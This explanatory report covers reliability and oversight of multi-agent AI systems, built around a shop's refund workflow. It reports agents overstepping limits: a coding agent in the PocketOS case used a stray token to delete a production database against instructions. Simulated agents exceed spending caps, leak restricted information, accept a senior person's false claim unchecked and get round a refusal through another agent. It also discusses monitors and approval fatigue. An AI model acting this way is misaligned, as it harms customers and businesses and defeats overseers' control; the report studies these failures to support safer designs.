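Only the payment service can save the key and the payment together. If the agent kept its own list of handled approvals, a crash between making the payment and updating the list would cause the same problem as a crash before the agent saves its position.

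The key also shouldn't come from the event's identifier. That identifier would stay the same if the bus delivered the event twice, but would differ if the supervisor's screen published the approval twice as separate events. The key "case-4417-refund-1" stays the same in both cases. If the shop later owes the customer another refund in the same case, the approval screen can issue "case-4417-refund-2".

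The shop should store the complete request along with the key, because after a restart an agent may propose €55 where it had previously requested €60. Under Stripe's rules, the bank would reject the changed request. This is better than paying twice, but someone would still have to resolve the discrepancy.

### Sagas and compensating actions

A key ensures that the bank pays only once, but the payment may have been a mistake. A database can cancel an unfinished change as if it had never happened, but the shop can't cancel a whole refund this way because the bank, the email provider and the accounting software each keep their own records.

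Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed a way to handle long processes such as insurance claims. Treating a claim as one database transaction could lock its records for hours or days. They instead split the process into short steps, T₁ to Tₙ, and gave each step that might need undoing a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and so on. They called such a process a saga. The system guarantees that one of two things happens:

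- all the steps finish: T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ;
- the process stops after step j, and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order: T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁.

A compensating action offsets a step without necessarily restoring the earlier state. For example, if a step reserves an airline seat, its compensating action cancels the reservation. The cancellation can't just reset the number of reservations to its old value, because other customers may have booked seats in the meantime.

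Experienced engineers sometimes accept undo steps that leave things worse than before. Oxide, which makes computers for data centres, uses a saga to delete a disk. If the deletion fails partway, the undo step marks the disk as faulty, because other steps may already have destroyed what the disk needs to work. This is meant to let somebody start the deletion again.

The compensating action can also fail. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the system can then neither finish the process nor cancel it. They suggest writing a backup version of the action or having a programmer repair it by hand.

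The original design assumed a single database. When the steps run in separate services, the coordinator has to repeat a compensating request until it succeeds, so the request must be safe to repeat and must not fail for business reasons (Friedrichsen, 2024, *Beyond the saga pattern*). A bank can't guarantee that a refund won't fail for business reasons, because the customer may have spent the money.

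### Undoing the refund from the fourth step

Suppose the shop handles the €60 in four steps. On day 16, the accounting software rejects the last one because the shop had already paid this refund under another complaint about order 58213. The coordinator now has to work backwards:

| Step | Compensating action | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reserve €60 in the refund budget | release the €60 | nothing, if the money came back |
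| 2. Pay the customer €60 | ask the customer's bank to return it | the customer has withdrawn the money |
| 3. Email the customer about the refund | send a correction | the customer has read the first email |
| 4. Enter the refund in the accounts | none, because the step failed | nothing |

The coordinator starts with the correction email. The customer has already read the first message and may have spent the money because of it. The coordinator also can't explain in the correction what will happen next, because it hasn't yet asked for the money back.

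The coordinator then asks the customer's bank to return the €60, and the bank replies that the account is empty. If the coordinator still released the €60 in the budget, the budget would include money that the shop no longer has. It should instead stop and pass the case to an employee, who will probably write off the €60.

In a passage that Friedrichsen quotes, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for a letter by sending a second one, and for a cheque by asking the bank to stop it, which works only if nobody has cashed it yet.

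Ordering the steps differently would have prevented most of this. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, divides steps into three kinds. Some can be compensated. One, called the pivot, commits the process to going forward. Every step after the pivot must eventually succeed if the system keeps retrying it.

In the refund, the payment should be the pivot. The shop would first reserve the money and enter the refund in the accounts, both of which are easy to reverse. The accounting software would have rejected the duplicate before any money moved. Only the email would come after the payment. If the customer's email address no longer works, an employee can send a letter, and nobody needs to recover the €60.

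The coordinator also has to find out whether a payment went through before compensating for it. Suppose a request to pay a customer €60 times out, and the shop takes the money back by charging the customer's card. If the bank never made the payment, the customer loses €60. The charge can time out too, so it needs its own key.

### Who chooses the compensating action

Rollback seems to be rare in systems for long-lived agents. Ding and colleagues, who surveyed 435 works, call it "the rarest capability" and found more research on collecting and retrieving stored information than on governing or recovering it. Their survey covers memory, permissions, open tasks and outside commitments, but is not meant to be exhaustive.

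Three systems that do offer it divide the work between the model and ordinary code in different ways:

| System | Who chooses the compensating action | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | the model, while planning | when the generated workflow fails |
| Robust Agent Compensation (RAC) | a developer or the tool's definition, otherwise the model | when retries and alternatives fail, using a log of what happened |
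| Atomix | code written for each tool | when a group of actions is cancelled |

*SagaLLM* (2025) pairs every operation with a compensating one, as in the original sagas. According to *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026), a model writes SagaLLM's plan, a person validates it, and a model turns it into a program. The model also chooses the compensating action for each tool and the information to pass to it. If an unexpected failure makes the plan unworkable, the system plans again.

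RAC lets the agent choose its steps as it goes and records every tool call in a log. After a failure, it retries if the problem seems temporary and then looks for an alternative tool. If both fail, code reads the log and compensates for the completed calls in reverse order. The agent then receives a summary of what happened.

RAC and SagaLLM did about equally well on simulated customer service. Both succeeded on 97% of airline tasks. RAC succeeded on 100% of retail tasks and 99% of telecom tasks, compared with 98% and 100% for SagaLLM. Stopping safely without finishing the task counted as success.

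Perera and colleagues also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In one, an agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so the agent has to cancel the first two. They ran each task three times with two models. The table shows how many of the nine runs succeeded:

| System | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 0 | 3 |
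| Ordinary agent with instructions on recovery | 3 | 6 |
| SagaLLM | 4 | 1 |
| RAC | 8 | 6 |

RAC was clearly ahead with the weaker model. With the stronger one, it did no better than an ordinary agent with good instructions, and no system succeeded at the group booking. Nine runs are too few for firm conclusions, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's published code before testing it.

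The results also don't show whether a model or a developer chooses better compensating actions, because the model chose them in both RAC and SagaLLM in the main tests. The systems differed mostly in whether code carried out the rollback from a log of real events. Using code for this seems to have helped with the weaker model. When Perera and colleagues removed the limits on SagaLLM in one task, it replanned ten times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions, which would be intolerable at a refund desk handling real payments.

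RAC would need changes before it handled money. If it can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, so a rollback could finish without correcting an email that the customer has read. Its response to a timeout also risks a duplicate payment. If the bank paid but the reply got lost, a retry without an idempotency key would pay again, and an alternative payment tool could too.

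### Holding back what nobody can undo

*Atomix* leaves none of these choices to the model. A developer writes a small adapter for each tool, which classifies the tool's effects and supplies a compensating action where one exists. In its travel example, the agent books a flight, a hotel and a car immediately because it can cancel them, sometimes for a fee. The confirmation email waits until all the actions are ready to become final. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

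In one test, agents handled 30 simulated retail tasks while each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. Atomix finished 57% of the tasks correctly, with no duplicates or leftovers. Six of the seven alternatives, including one that relied on compensating actions alone, managed 7% or less. The seventh, which restored a saved state and replayed the work, reached 53%, one task fewer than Atomix, but replay can't take back a sent email. In a separate test, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that shouldn't have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

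Adding recovery software doesn't always improve results. Creadore (2026), in *From Proposal to Verified Effect*, added planning, checking and rollback to a command-line agent. The agent passed 17 of 36 trials both with and without the additions, but produced about 50% more output text with them. The experiment used only 12 different tasks, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Holding actions back works only if the adapter classifies them correctly. If a developer listed a bank transfer as reversible because refunds and charges can offset each other, the transfer would go out immediately. The shop should treat it as irreversible, even if most customers would return the money.

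Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions either both succeed or both fail. It would release the refund payment and the email one after the other, and the second could fail after the first had succeeded. Atomix reports this as a partial result for an operator to resolve. The shop should release the payment first, because a missing explanation would hurt the customer less than a missing €60.

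If the payment times out, the software should record its outcome as unknown. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps that status after a restart for any action it sent without receiving a result. It doesn't resend the action automatically, and it checks with the outside service only if that service offers a way to do so. At the refund desk, the email to the customer would wait until the bank confirmed the payment, and an employee would call the bank if no confirmation came.

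## When every step is permitted but the process breaks the rules

A payment can go out exactly once, to the right account, and still break the shop's rules. Suppose the shop lets three agents grant small credits but requires a supervisor's approval once the credits on an order total more than €50. On day 2, a delivery agent refunds the customer's €15 express fee. On day 4, a billing agent gives €25 for a confusing invoice. On day 6, a retention agent, whose job is to keep unhappy customers, adds €30. No agent asks for approval because each credit is below €50, but the credits on order 58213 now total €70.

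No agent crashed or misread a record, all three completed their tasks, and the customer is happy. A company that tests each agent separately, or counts resolved complaints, won't find anything wrong.

### What counts as an interaction failure

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied failures of this kind at LMU Munich, Microsoft and the University of Notre Dame. They start from a rule that the whole process has to keep, such as a spending cap or a limit on who may see a record. A run counts as an interaction failure if it meets four criteria:

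1. There is an identifiable point where agents or their records meet, such as a handoff, a review or a series of payments.
2. That point contributes to the violation, for example by causing it, enlarging it, authorising it or missing it in a check.
3. The process actually breaks the rule at the point where it matters.
4. Specific steps in the log show how the first three are connected.

An agent that overspends its own limit has failed individually. If an agent invents a figure and the next one repeats it with all its caveats, the second agent has only passed the error on. The error becomes an interaction failure if, for example, the second agent's record marks the figure as verified and a wrong decision follows.

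An interaction failure can happen even when agents know how much has already been paid. In one of the simulated runs, three payments of $15, $20 and $5 had used up a customer's $40 cap. The billing agent read that total and paid another $10. The next agent read the new total of $50 and paid $15. Each payment was within the $20 that an agent could approve alone, but the customer received $65.

### Four workflows and how often they failed

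Ma and colleagues built five small simulated workflows and tested ten models in each. They analysed 1,158 runs, of which 138 were supplementary. Four of the workflows had these results:

| Workflow | Rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Five service agents can each give a customer credit | the total stays within $40 a quarter | 47 of 60 (78%) |
| An assistant asks a specialist a question for an employee | the employee receives only permitted information | 70 of 90 (78%) |
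| A coordinator picks a contract reviewer | the contract goes to the only reviewer with access to company policies | 149 of 240 (62%) |
| Six agents handle a discount request | the email to the customer gives the true status | 38 of 150 (25%) |

In the credit workflow, the customer contacted the five agents in turn and asked for compensation without mentioning earlier payments. The cap was in a handbook that the agents could search, but no software enforced it. The agents also had reasons not to check the payment history. Checking took six simulated minutes, and most agents had only six to ten minutes per request. A large enough credit also raised the customer-satisfaction score. Stronger performance pressure increased the number of violations from 21 to 26 in 30 runs.

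In 69% of the runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it already had the earlier total in its context, so sharing information would not have solved the problem. Agents searched the policy in few runs and acknowledged the cap in only one. Full histories, which Yan recommends, help only if agents also look up the rule and apply it.

The second workflow began with an employee's legitimate planning question. The assistant couldn't open the relevant record, so it asked a human resources, finance or security specialist that could. The specialist often included information the employee wasn't allowed to see, such as a supplier's sealed bid, and the assistant passed on 70 of 73 such answers. The specialists could have asked what the employee was permitted to receive, but none did in 90 runs.

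In the contract workflow, the coordinator had a 12-hour deadline, and the legal agent realistically estimated that it would need several days. The coordinator sent most contracts to a general analyst, which found the decisive problem in 35% of its reviews, compared with 84% for the legal agent. Relaxing the coordinator's deadline reduced wrong assignments from 23 to 6 in 30 runs.

The discount workflow started with a finance manager who was personally inclined to support an 18% discount that the pricing committee had not approved. In 94% of the runs that Ma and colleagues could assess, the first summary dropped the manager's hedge. The customer database then had four status values, none of which fitted the situation. Some customers eventually read that the company had approved the discount.

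Adding more detailed fields to the database didn't help. Wrong emails rose from 9 to 12 in 30 runs. The increase could be chance, but Ma and colleagues suspect that agents treat a filled-in approval field as proof that somebody checked. The refund desk should therefore fill a field such as "approved by" from the supervisor's screen and not let an agent write it.

These percentages show how easily the failures happen in workflows that make them possible, not how often they happen in companies. In the credit workflow, software blocked agents from mentioning past compensation in their handoffs. In the specialist workflow, Ma and colleagues deliberately left out the employee's permissions and encouraged the specialist to trust its colleague and answer fully.

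### When the request comes from somebody senior

The fifth workflow tested whether a reviewing agent treats a claim differently when a powerful person makes it. An internal software change had caused a payment system outage, but a reporter blamed an outside supplier. The agent could open up to two records before writing the official explanation.

Ma and colleagues kept the false conclusion the same but varied who made it. Reviewers blamed the supplier in 1.7% of 120 runs when the conclusion came from an intern, and in 20% of 120 runs when it came from a vice-president who controlled the reviewer's staffing and performance ratings.

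Reviewers seem to have made mistakes mainly because they didn't check the evidence. They opened no relevant evidence in 26 of the vice-president's runs, compared with 3 of the intern's. The supplier was blamed in 88% of those 26 runs, while only one of the 94 reviewers that opened evidence repeated the false claim. The reviewers chose whether to open the evidence, so some may have skipped it because they already believed the claim.

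A smaller experiment, with 48 runs, tested the effects of the requester's title and power separately. The error rate was 25 percentage points higher when the requester had power over the reviewer, though this could be chance (p = 0.07). The title of vice-president didn't raise it. In these simulations, opening restricted evidence took time, was visible to management and, under a powerful requester, counted against the reviewer's career.

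The vice-president's cases also closed fastest, in 36 simulated minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 for the others. A shop that judges its reviewing agents by speed would therefore favour those that investigate least. It could instead use ordinary code to reject any review that doesn't cite the carrier's record, whoever requested the refund.

### Changing the model and catching errors later

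No model was safest in all five workflows. Grok 4.3 sent a wrong discount status in only 1 of 15 runs, but let restricted information through in all 9 of its runs with the specialists. GPT-5.6 Terra did well on most tests, but exceeded the cap in 2 of 6 runs and disclosed restricted information in 6 of 9.

Each model had only 6 to 24 runs per workflow, so the exact rankings are uncertain. But the average rank correlation between workflows was 0.36, and Ma and colleagues calculated that it would usually have been higher, even with so few runs, if the models ranked the same in every workflow. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but a shop still can't infer from a model's good record on disclosures that it will respect a spending cap.

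Later steps often stopped an error before it did harm. In the discount workflow, 96 of 150 runs contained a wrong status at some point, but the agents caught the error in 60 of them before it reached the customer. The sales agent, which decided whether to send the email, caught 35 of those 60. In the contract workflow, only 6 of 240 runs failed at every stage through to approval.

The assistant in the specialist workflow, by contrast, stopped only 3 of 73 disclosures. Its task was to relay an answer, and it couldn't check that answer against the employee's permissions because it didn't have that information. A later step seems to help mainly when its job is to stop errors and it has the information to recognise them.

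### What the repairs changed

For each workflow, Ma and colleagues had one agent diagnose a failure, another change the workflow's code and a third review the change. They then ran the repaired version 20 times with one model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Workflow | Repair | Failures in 20 new runs |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | payment software adds up what all agents have paid the customer before it pays again | 0 |
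| Specialist's answer | software attaches the employee's identity and permitted fields to the request | 0 |
| Contract review | signing requires evidence from a substantive legal review of that contract | 0 |
| Outage explanation | an independent checker compares the explanation with the records before it becomes official | 0 |
| Discount status | the sales agent checks that approvals described as complete really are | 3 |

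After the discount repair, the workflow still had no single official record of the decision and depended on an agent comparing several documents. In the three failures, an outdated summary overwrote a real approval, or an earlier document turned a pending request into an approved one.

The result for credits should carry over to other models, because code that refuses any payment above the cap doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The other results are less certain. In the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol took part only in the credit workflow, so it has no earlier failure rate for the other four. Even with no failures in 20 runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 16%.

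The retests also provide fairly little evidence of how useful the repaired workflows are. In the specialist workflow, an answer counted as useful if it contained at least one relevant keyword. All 20 contracts in the retest were defective, so escalating them all was correct, but a workflow that never approved anything would have got the same score.

In the credit workflow, agents found another way around a refusal. After finance rejected a request, a different agent paid it under its own limit. The total stayed below $40, so the new check allowed the payment. The refund desk's payment service should therefore record refusals as well as payments, and block further credits for the same complaint until a supervisor reopens it.

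### Whose permission a subscriber uses

When an agent calls another program directly, it can pass on proof of who made the request. An agent that publishes an event may not have a list of the programs that will act on it. Each of those programs later acts with its own credentials (the password or token that identifies it to other systems).

Suppose a temporary employee at the shop is allowed to see delivery dates but not customers' bank details. The employee asks a chat agent about order 58213, and the agent publishes "order details requested". The evidence agent reads the event, opens the full customer record with its own credentials and publishes a summary that includes the bank details. The chat agent shows the summary to the employee.

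Every access was permitted. The employee was allowed to ask about the order, the evidence agent to open the record, and the chat agent to read the topic. The broker's limits on who can use a topic don't help, because they don't take into account whom a program is acting for.

Security engineers call the evidence agent in this example a confused deputy, because it uses its broad permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to this, since they generally aren't trained to question the authority behind an instruction. They recommend narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another, and checking them again before every privileged action.

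The second check matters more in a two-week process. If the shop withdraws a supervisor's authority on day 12, the supervisor's earlier approvals are still on the bus, and a restarted payment agent could read one and act on it. Reid and colleagues want such changes to interrupt running work, so the payment service has to look up the supervisor's current authority when it pays.

The fix for the specialist workflow could also work on an event bus. Every event in the chain would carry the name of the original requester and a list of what that person may receive. Software has to fill in these fields from the employee's login, because an agent could write any name. In one of the retests, agents tried to put the requester's identity into the text of the question, and the software rejected the request.

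The event should not contain the requester's actual token, because any subscriber to that topic could copy it and use it for something else.

This argument is based on how message buses work, because no experiment here compares a bus with direct calls. The credit workflow had a message bus, but the bus delivered each message only to a named receiver.

### The PocketOS deletion

Even a single agent can do great damage with a credential that has too many permissions. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that on 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies.

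In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), the founder describes how the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some credentials didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The deletion required an access token, which the agent found in a file unrelated to its task.

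PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete live databases. The deletion took one request and nine seconds. It also removed the backups stored with the volume, so PocketOS first had to restore a three-month-old copy.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the token gave access to the whole account. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but the programming interface the agent used carried them out at once. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to the interface.

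The two accounts disagree about who could have prevented this. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice clear. Both companies had reputations to protect, but they agree that the token allowed far more than its job required.

Unlike in the case of the three credits, the agent that made the deletion also broke an instruction not to run destructive commands the user hadn't requested. But Railway's software had no access to that instruction, and the request came with a valid token. Crane concludes that tokens and interfaces have to enforce such limits, because instructions in a prompt are only advisory.

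At the refund desk, the evidence agent's token should be read-only. The payment agent could receive a new token after each approval, for example one that is valid for a day and allows only a refund of up to €60 on case 4417. Such narrow tokens would have limited the damage at PocketOS, but three agents holding them could still give one customer €70 between them.

### Checks inside each tool and checks on the whole process

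A tool can enforce a rule if everything relevant passes through it. If all the shop's credits go through one payment service, that service can add them up. But if the €30 is a voucher from the marketing system and the €15 goes back through the card company, neither system has the total. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) describes how a workflow can put together an unauthorised action even though every local check passes.

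*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that checks actions from outside the agents. FORGE records messages, approvals and tool results from all agents, and uses a version of Lamport's "happened before" relation to record which events could have influenced which others. Before an agent acts, FORGE tests the action against written rules and this history.

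One of FORGE's rules blocks an email to an outsider if the email depends on both an untrusted document and a confidential file. Either one alone would be acceptable, so a check on the email tool has to use the email's history. In tests with malicious instructions hidden in documents, FORGE was about as secure as an established method and let agents complete substantially more of their tasks.

FORGE can guarantee compliance only if the rules are right and every action goes through it. An agent that finds a token on a disk and contacts the bank directly, as the agent at PocketOS contacted Railway, would bypass the check. The bank should therefore accept payment requests only from the shop's payment service.

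Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Policy-Compliant Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI*, check several agents' proposed actions together. Their system, CAMCO, works in rounds:

1. Each agent proposes an action.
2. CAMCO replaces any forbidden proposal with the nearest permitted one.
3. It tests whether the combined actions follow company policy and keep the total risk below a limit.
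4. If they fail, it increases the penalty for risk and the agents propose again. After a set number of rounds, it falls back to a safe state or asks a person.

They compared CAMCO with other methods in 500 simulated runs of a payment-approval process. "Value kept" is the benefit of the accepted actions as a share of what the agents could have achieved without any rules:

| Method | Policy violations | Runs without a permitted result | Value kept |
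|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 23.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent limits its own risk | 4.6% | 3.2% | 93.4% |
| Fixed rules that reject forbidden actions | 0% | 12.8% | 71.3% |
| CAMCO | 0% | 1.2% | 96.8% |

The limits on individual agents left some violations, which supports checking actions together. Like CAMCO, the fixed rules prevented every violation, so compliance doesn't require negotiation. CAMCO's advantage is that fewer cases get stuck. Its 0% violation rate follows from its design, because it accepts only combinations of actions that pass the policy test.

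The second step could underpay refunds. The nearest permitted alternative to an unapproved €60 refund is €50, which needs no supervisor, so CAMCO might pay the customer €10 too little and skip the approval. The shop's three credits were also days apart, so a check on simultaneous proposals would miss them unless it included past payments.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain et al., 2026) tested a check on combined actions with a real language model. The agent broke a rule about combined consent in 22 of 60 runs, although each individual action was permitted. A guard that checked only whether actions fitted the user's request didn't measurably help, while one that checked the actions in combination prevented all the violations. In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every type of violation, so the choice of model can matter too.

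### Rules that no single case can reveal

Some rules can't be checked from one case alone, even with its complete history. Suppose the shop lets refunds depend on the price and the delay, but not on a customer's health. Two customers make identical complaints, except that one mentions an illness. The decision agent offers one customer €60 and the other €40. Both amounts are permitted, and the problem is visible only when somebody compares the cases.

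Pandey and colleagues define a rule of this kind for information that an agent discloses. For any two runs t and t′:

if low(t) = low(t′) and D(hi(t)) = D(hi(t′)), then α(obs(t)) = α(obs(t′)).

Here low is the ordinary input, such as the task, and hi is the sensitive context. D selects the part of that context the agent may use, and α selects the part of the agent's output that matters. If two runs differ only in information the agent isn't allowed to use, that part of the output must be the same in both.

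They prove that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't detect any violation of this rule. A single run always agrees with itself and so can't break the rule, which means flagging one would always be a false alarm. The proof holds however good the monitor's model is. Nine models approved almost every action when they judged actions individually, but flagged the violation when they could compare both runs.

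Comparing one pair of cases isn't conclusive either, because a language model's proposals vary by chance. The shop could take a few hundred old complaints, add or remove the mention of an illness, and run each version through the decision agent many times without paying out any of the offers. A consistent difference between the average offers with and without the illness would show that the agent was using information it shouldn't.

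## How people can supervise a process they do not watch

If people handled complaints, one employee might have the whole file for case 4417 and would contact the carrier when its record didn't arrive. With agents on an event bus, no screen shows the whole case unless somebody builds one. The reasons for the €60 are scattered across several agents' prompts and messages. Nobody is waiting for the next step either, so nobody notices if it doesn't happen.

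A screen that lists every event labelled 4417 is easy to build and restores part of the supervisor's view. It would show that the decision agent proposed €60, but not which sentence in the evidence led to that amount. Reid and colleagues suggest attaching a short, human-readable header to every handoff, giving the objective, sender, receiver, delegated task and relevant context. But a header written by an agent can be as wrong as the message it describes.

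Companies also have to decide what people should do with this view. People could approve each consequential action, or handle only exceptions and check a sample of the rest. They could instead write rules for code to enforce, or have other models monitor the agents.

### Approving each consequential action

The best argument for approval is that it comes before the harm. If the supervisor rejects a refund on day 11, nobody has to recover the money on day 16, and it is clear who made the decision. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and acts on it.

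Agents seem to follow clear instructions to ask for approval before acting. In one part of *DelegationBench* (2026), they acted without a required approval in only 2 of 600 cases. In practice, 68% of deployed systems run at most ten steps before a person intervenes, according to a finding by Pan and colleagues cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

The difficulty is the number of approvals. Suppose a large retailer handles 10,000 cases a day, each with six consequential actions, such as granting a credit or changing an account number. At 30 seconds per approval, reviewers need

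10,000 × 6 × 30 seconds = 1,800,000 seconds = 500 hours a day.

At thirty seconds per approval, the retailer would need 63 people approving requests for eight hours without a break. Thirty seconds is barely enough time to open the carrier's record. At three minutes per approval, the retailer would need 375 people.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L is the time needed to review each one properly, and C is the reviewers' available time. If V × L stays above C, people may still click "approve" on every request, but they can't review them all properly.

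### How well reviewers catch errors

The largest recent test of human approvals comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

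The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a supervisor responsible for real money. Anthropic also published the results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. But its figures from actual use support the same conclusion, with users approving 97% of permission requests. They rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people pay more attention to a few larger decisions, although some rejections may reflect taste. The refund desk could therefore ask its supervisor to review one complete proposal per case, with the evidence attached, instead of six separate actions.

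People did better in an experiment where problems were more frequent. Ting Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, analysed 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The study compared three ways of giving permission:

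| Who decides | Requests per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 s |
| A model allows some actions and the person decides the rest | 10.0 | 54% | 120 s |
| The person sets rules beforehand | 10.9 | 40% | 129 s |

In the second design, the model passed all seven overreaching actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Escalating the right cases is therefore not enough if people approve them anyway. Some approvals were fairly harmless, though. When people reviewed every action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% allowed a public post about the trip.

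Suppose 1% of the retailer's 60,000 daily actions are wrong. Reviewers who caught 60% of the 600 errors would miss 240, and reviewers who caught 13.6% would miss 518. In the second case, managers would see about 82 caught errors a day and might conclude that the reviews were working.

Better displays may not help much. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, participants used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. One participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two.

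The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error. The studies are small, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar finding from 36 people overseeing a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific faults. At the refund desk, a reviewer can expose a particular error by asking "Does the carrier's record show express delivery?" instead of "Does this look right?"

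### Handling exceptions and sampling the rest

Supporters of the second view want people to focus on the cases that need their attention. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at the networking company Extreme Networks, argues that people should check outcomes and whether a system stayed within its limits, rather than review every action.

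*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) uses a simulation to show why sending a reviewer fewer requests could be safer. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes until it reaches its capacity, a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each additional review, down to 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer was sent all 125 test actions, compared with 42% when it was sent only the riskiest 64%. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue, and it doesn't show how quickly real people tire. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that the assumption is reasonable, but not that 64% is the right share to review.

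The savings can be large. The time per review in this table is invented, but it allows for more careful reading:

| What people review | Reviews a day | Time each | Person-hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every consequential action | 60,000 | 30 seconds | 500 |
| One action in a tenth of cases | 1,000 | 3 minutes | 50 |
| A random 1% of cases | 100 | 10 minutes | 17 |

The number of exceptions people must handle depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. At 10,000 cases a day, the difference is 960 reviews a day. Before choosing a system, a company should therefore measure how much review each one needs as well as its accuracy.

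Silent failures don't raise exceptions. When the evidence agent leaves out the express delivery and the customer gets €45, employees get no alert. A random sample can include such a case, but this may take a long time. With a 1% sample, a recurring fault occurs about 100 times on average before a reviewer draws an example, and there is a one in twenty chance that it occurs about 300 times or more. If it affects ten cases a day, the average delay is ten days, and many of the payments will have gone out by then.

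The delay is longer if reviewers don't always recognise the fault. If they catch 60% of the faulty cases they draw, the fault occurs about 167 times on average by the time they catch it. They would be more likely to recognise it if they started from the carrier's record and the order, because they can't tell from the agents' summary alone what it omits.

Random sampling can also miss rare faults. If reviewers read 100 random cases a day for 20 days and find nothing wrong, the true fault rate could still plausibly be 0.15%, or 15 cases a day. The retailer can catch more faults by sampling more heavily where it expects trouble. For example, reviewers could read 10% of refunds between €40 and €50, just under the approval limit. A fault confined to those refunds would then occur about ten times, on average, before reviewers saw it.

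### Enforcing rules in code

Code can apply the same check to the 60,000th action as to the first. Under this view, people supervise by writing, testing and changing the rules, and the number of cases hardly affects their workload. This is the strongest option for limits that somebody can state exactly, such as €50 in credits per order, provided that the code adds up all the credits on an order.

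However, people often don't want to decide in advance. In Ting Yan's experiment, participants could set each of four kinds of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests came, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. The participants with rules did worse overall than those without, although the study added some people to this group without random assignment. An "ask a supervisor" rule takes up a supervisor's time, so a company should estimate how many requests it will cause.

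People also disagree about which actions are safe. Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. Of 125 actions by coding agents, the cautious reviewer considered 45 safe and the pragmatic one 87. A shop's real finance and customer-service managers could easily differ as much about goodwill payments.

Some rules also depend on a judgement that code can't make. Ting Yan tested a program in which a model sorted tools into categories such as spending and deleting, so that code could apply the user's rules. Under a simulated "never" rule, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule covered and stopped 4% of the tools it didn't cover. The €50 limit doesn't have this problem because code can compare two numbers, but a rule about "vulnerable customers" would.

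A permitted action can still be wrong. For example, code can check that a €45 refund is under the limit, but it can't tell whether the customer deserved €60. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners and a survey, found that people care whether the agent may take an action, whether the action matches what they wanted, and whether they can undo it.

### Letting other models watch

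A model can read every message in all 10,000 cases. In Anthropic's test, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. It caught 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers caught only 6 that it had allowed.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions with the automated check. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own settings and a model graded the harm.

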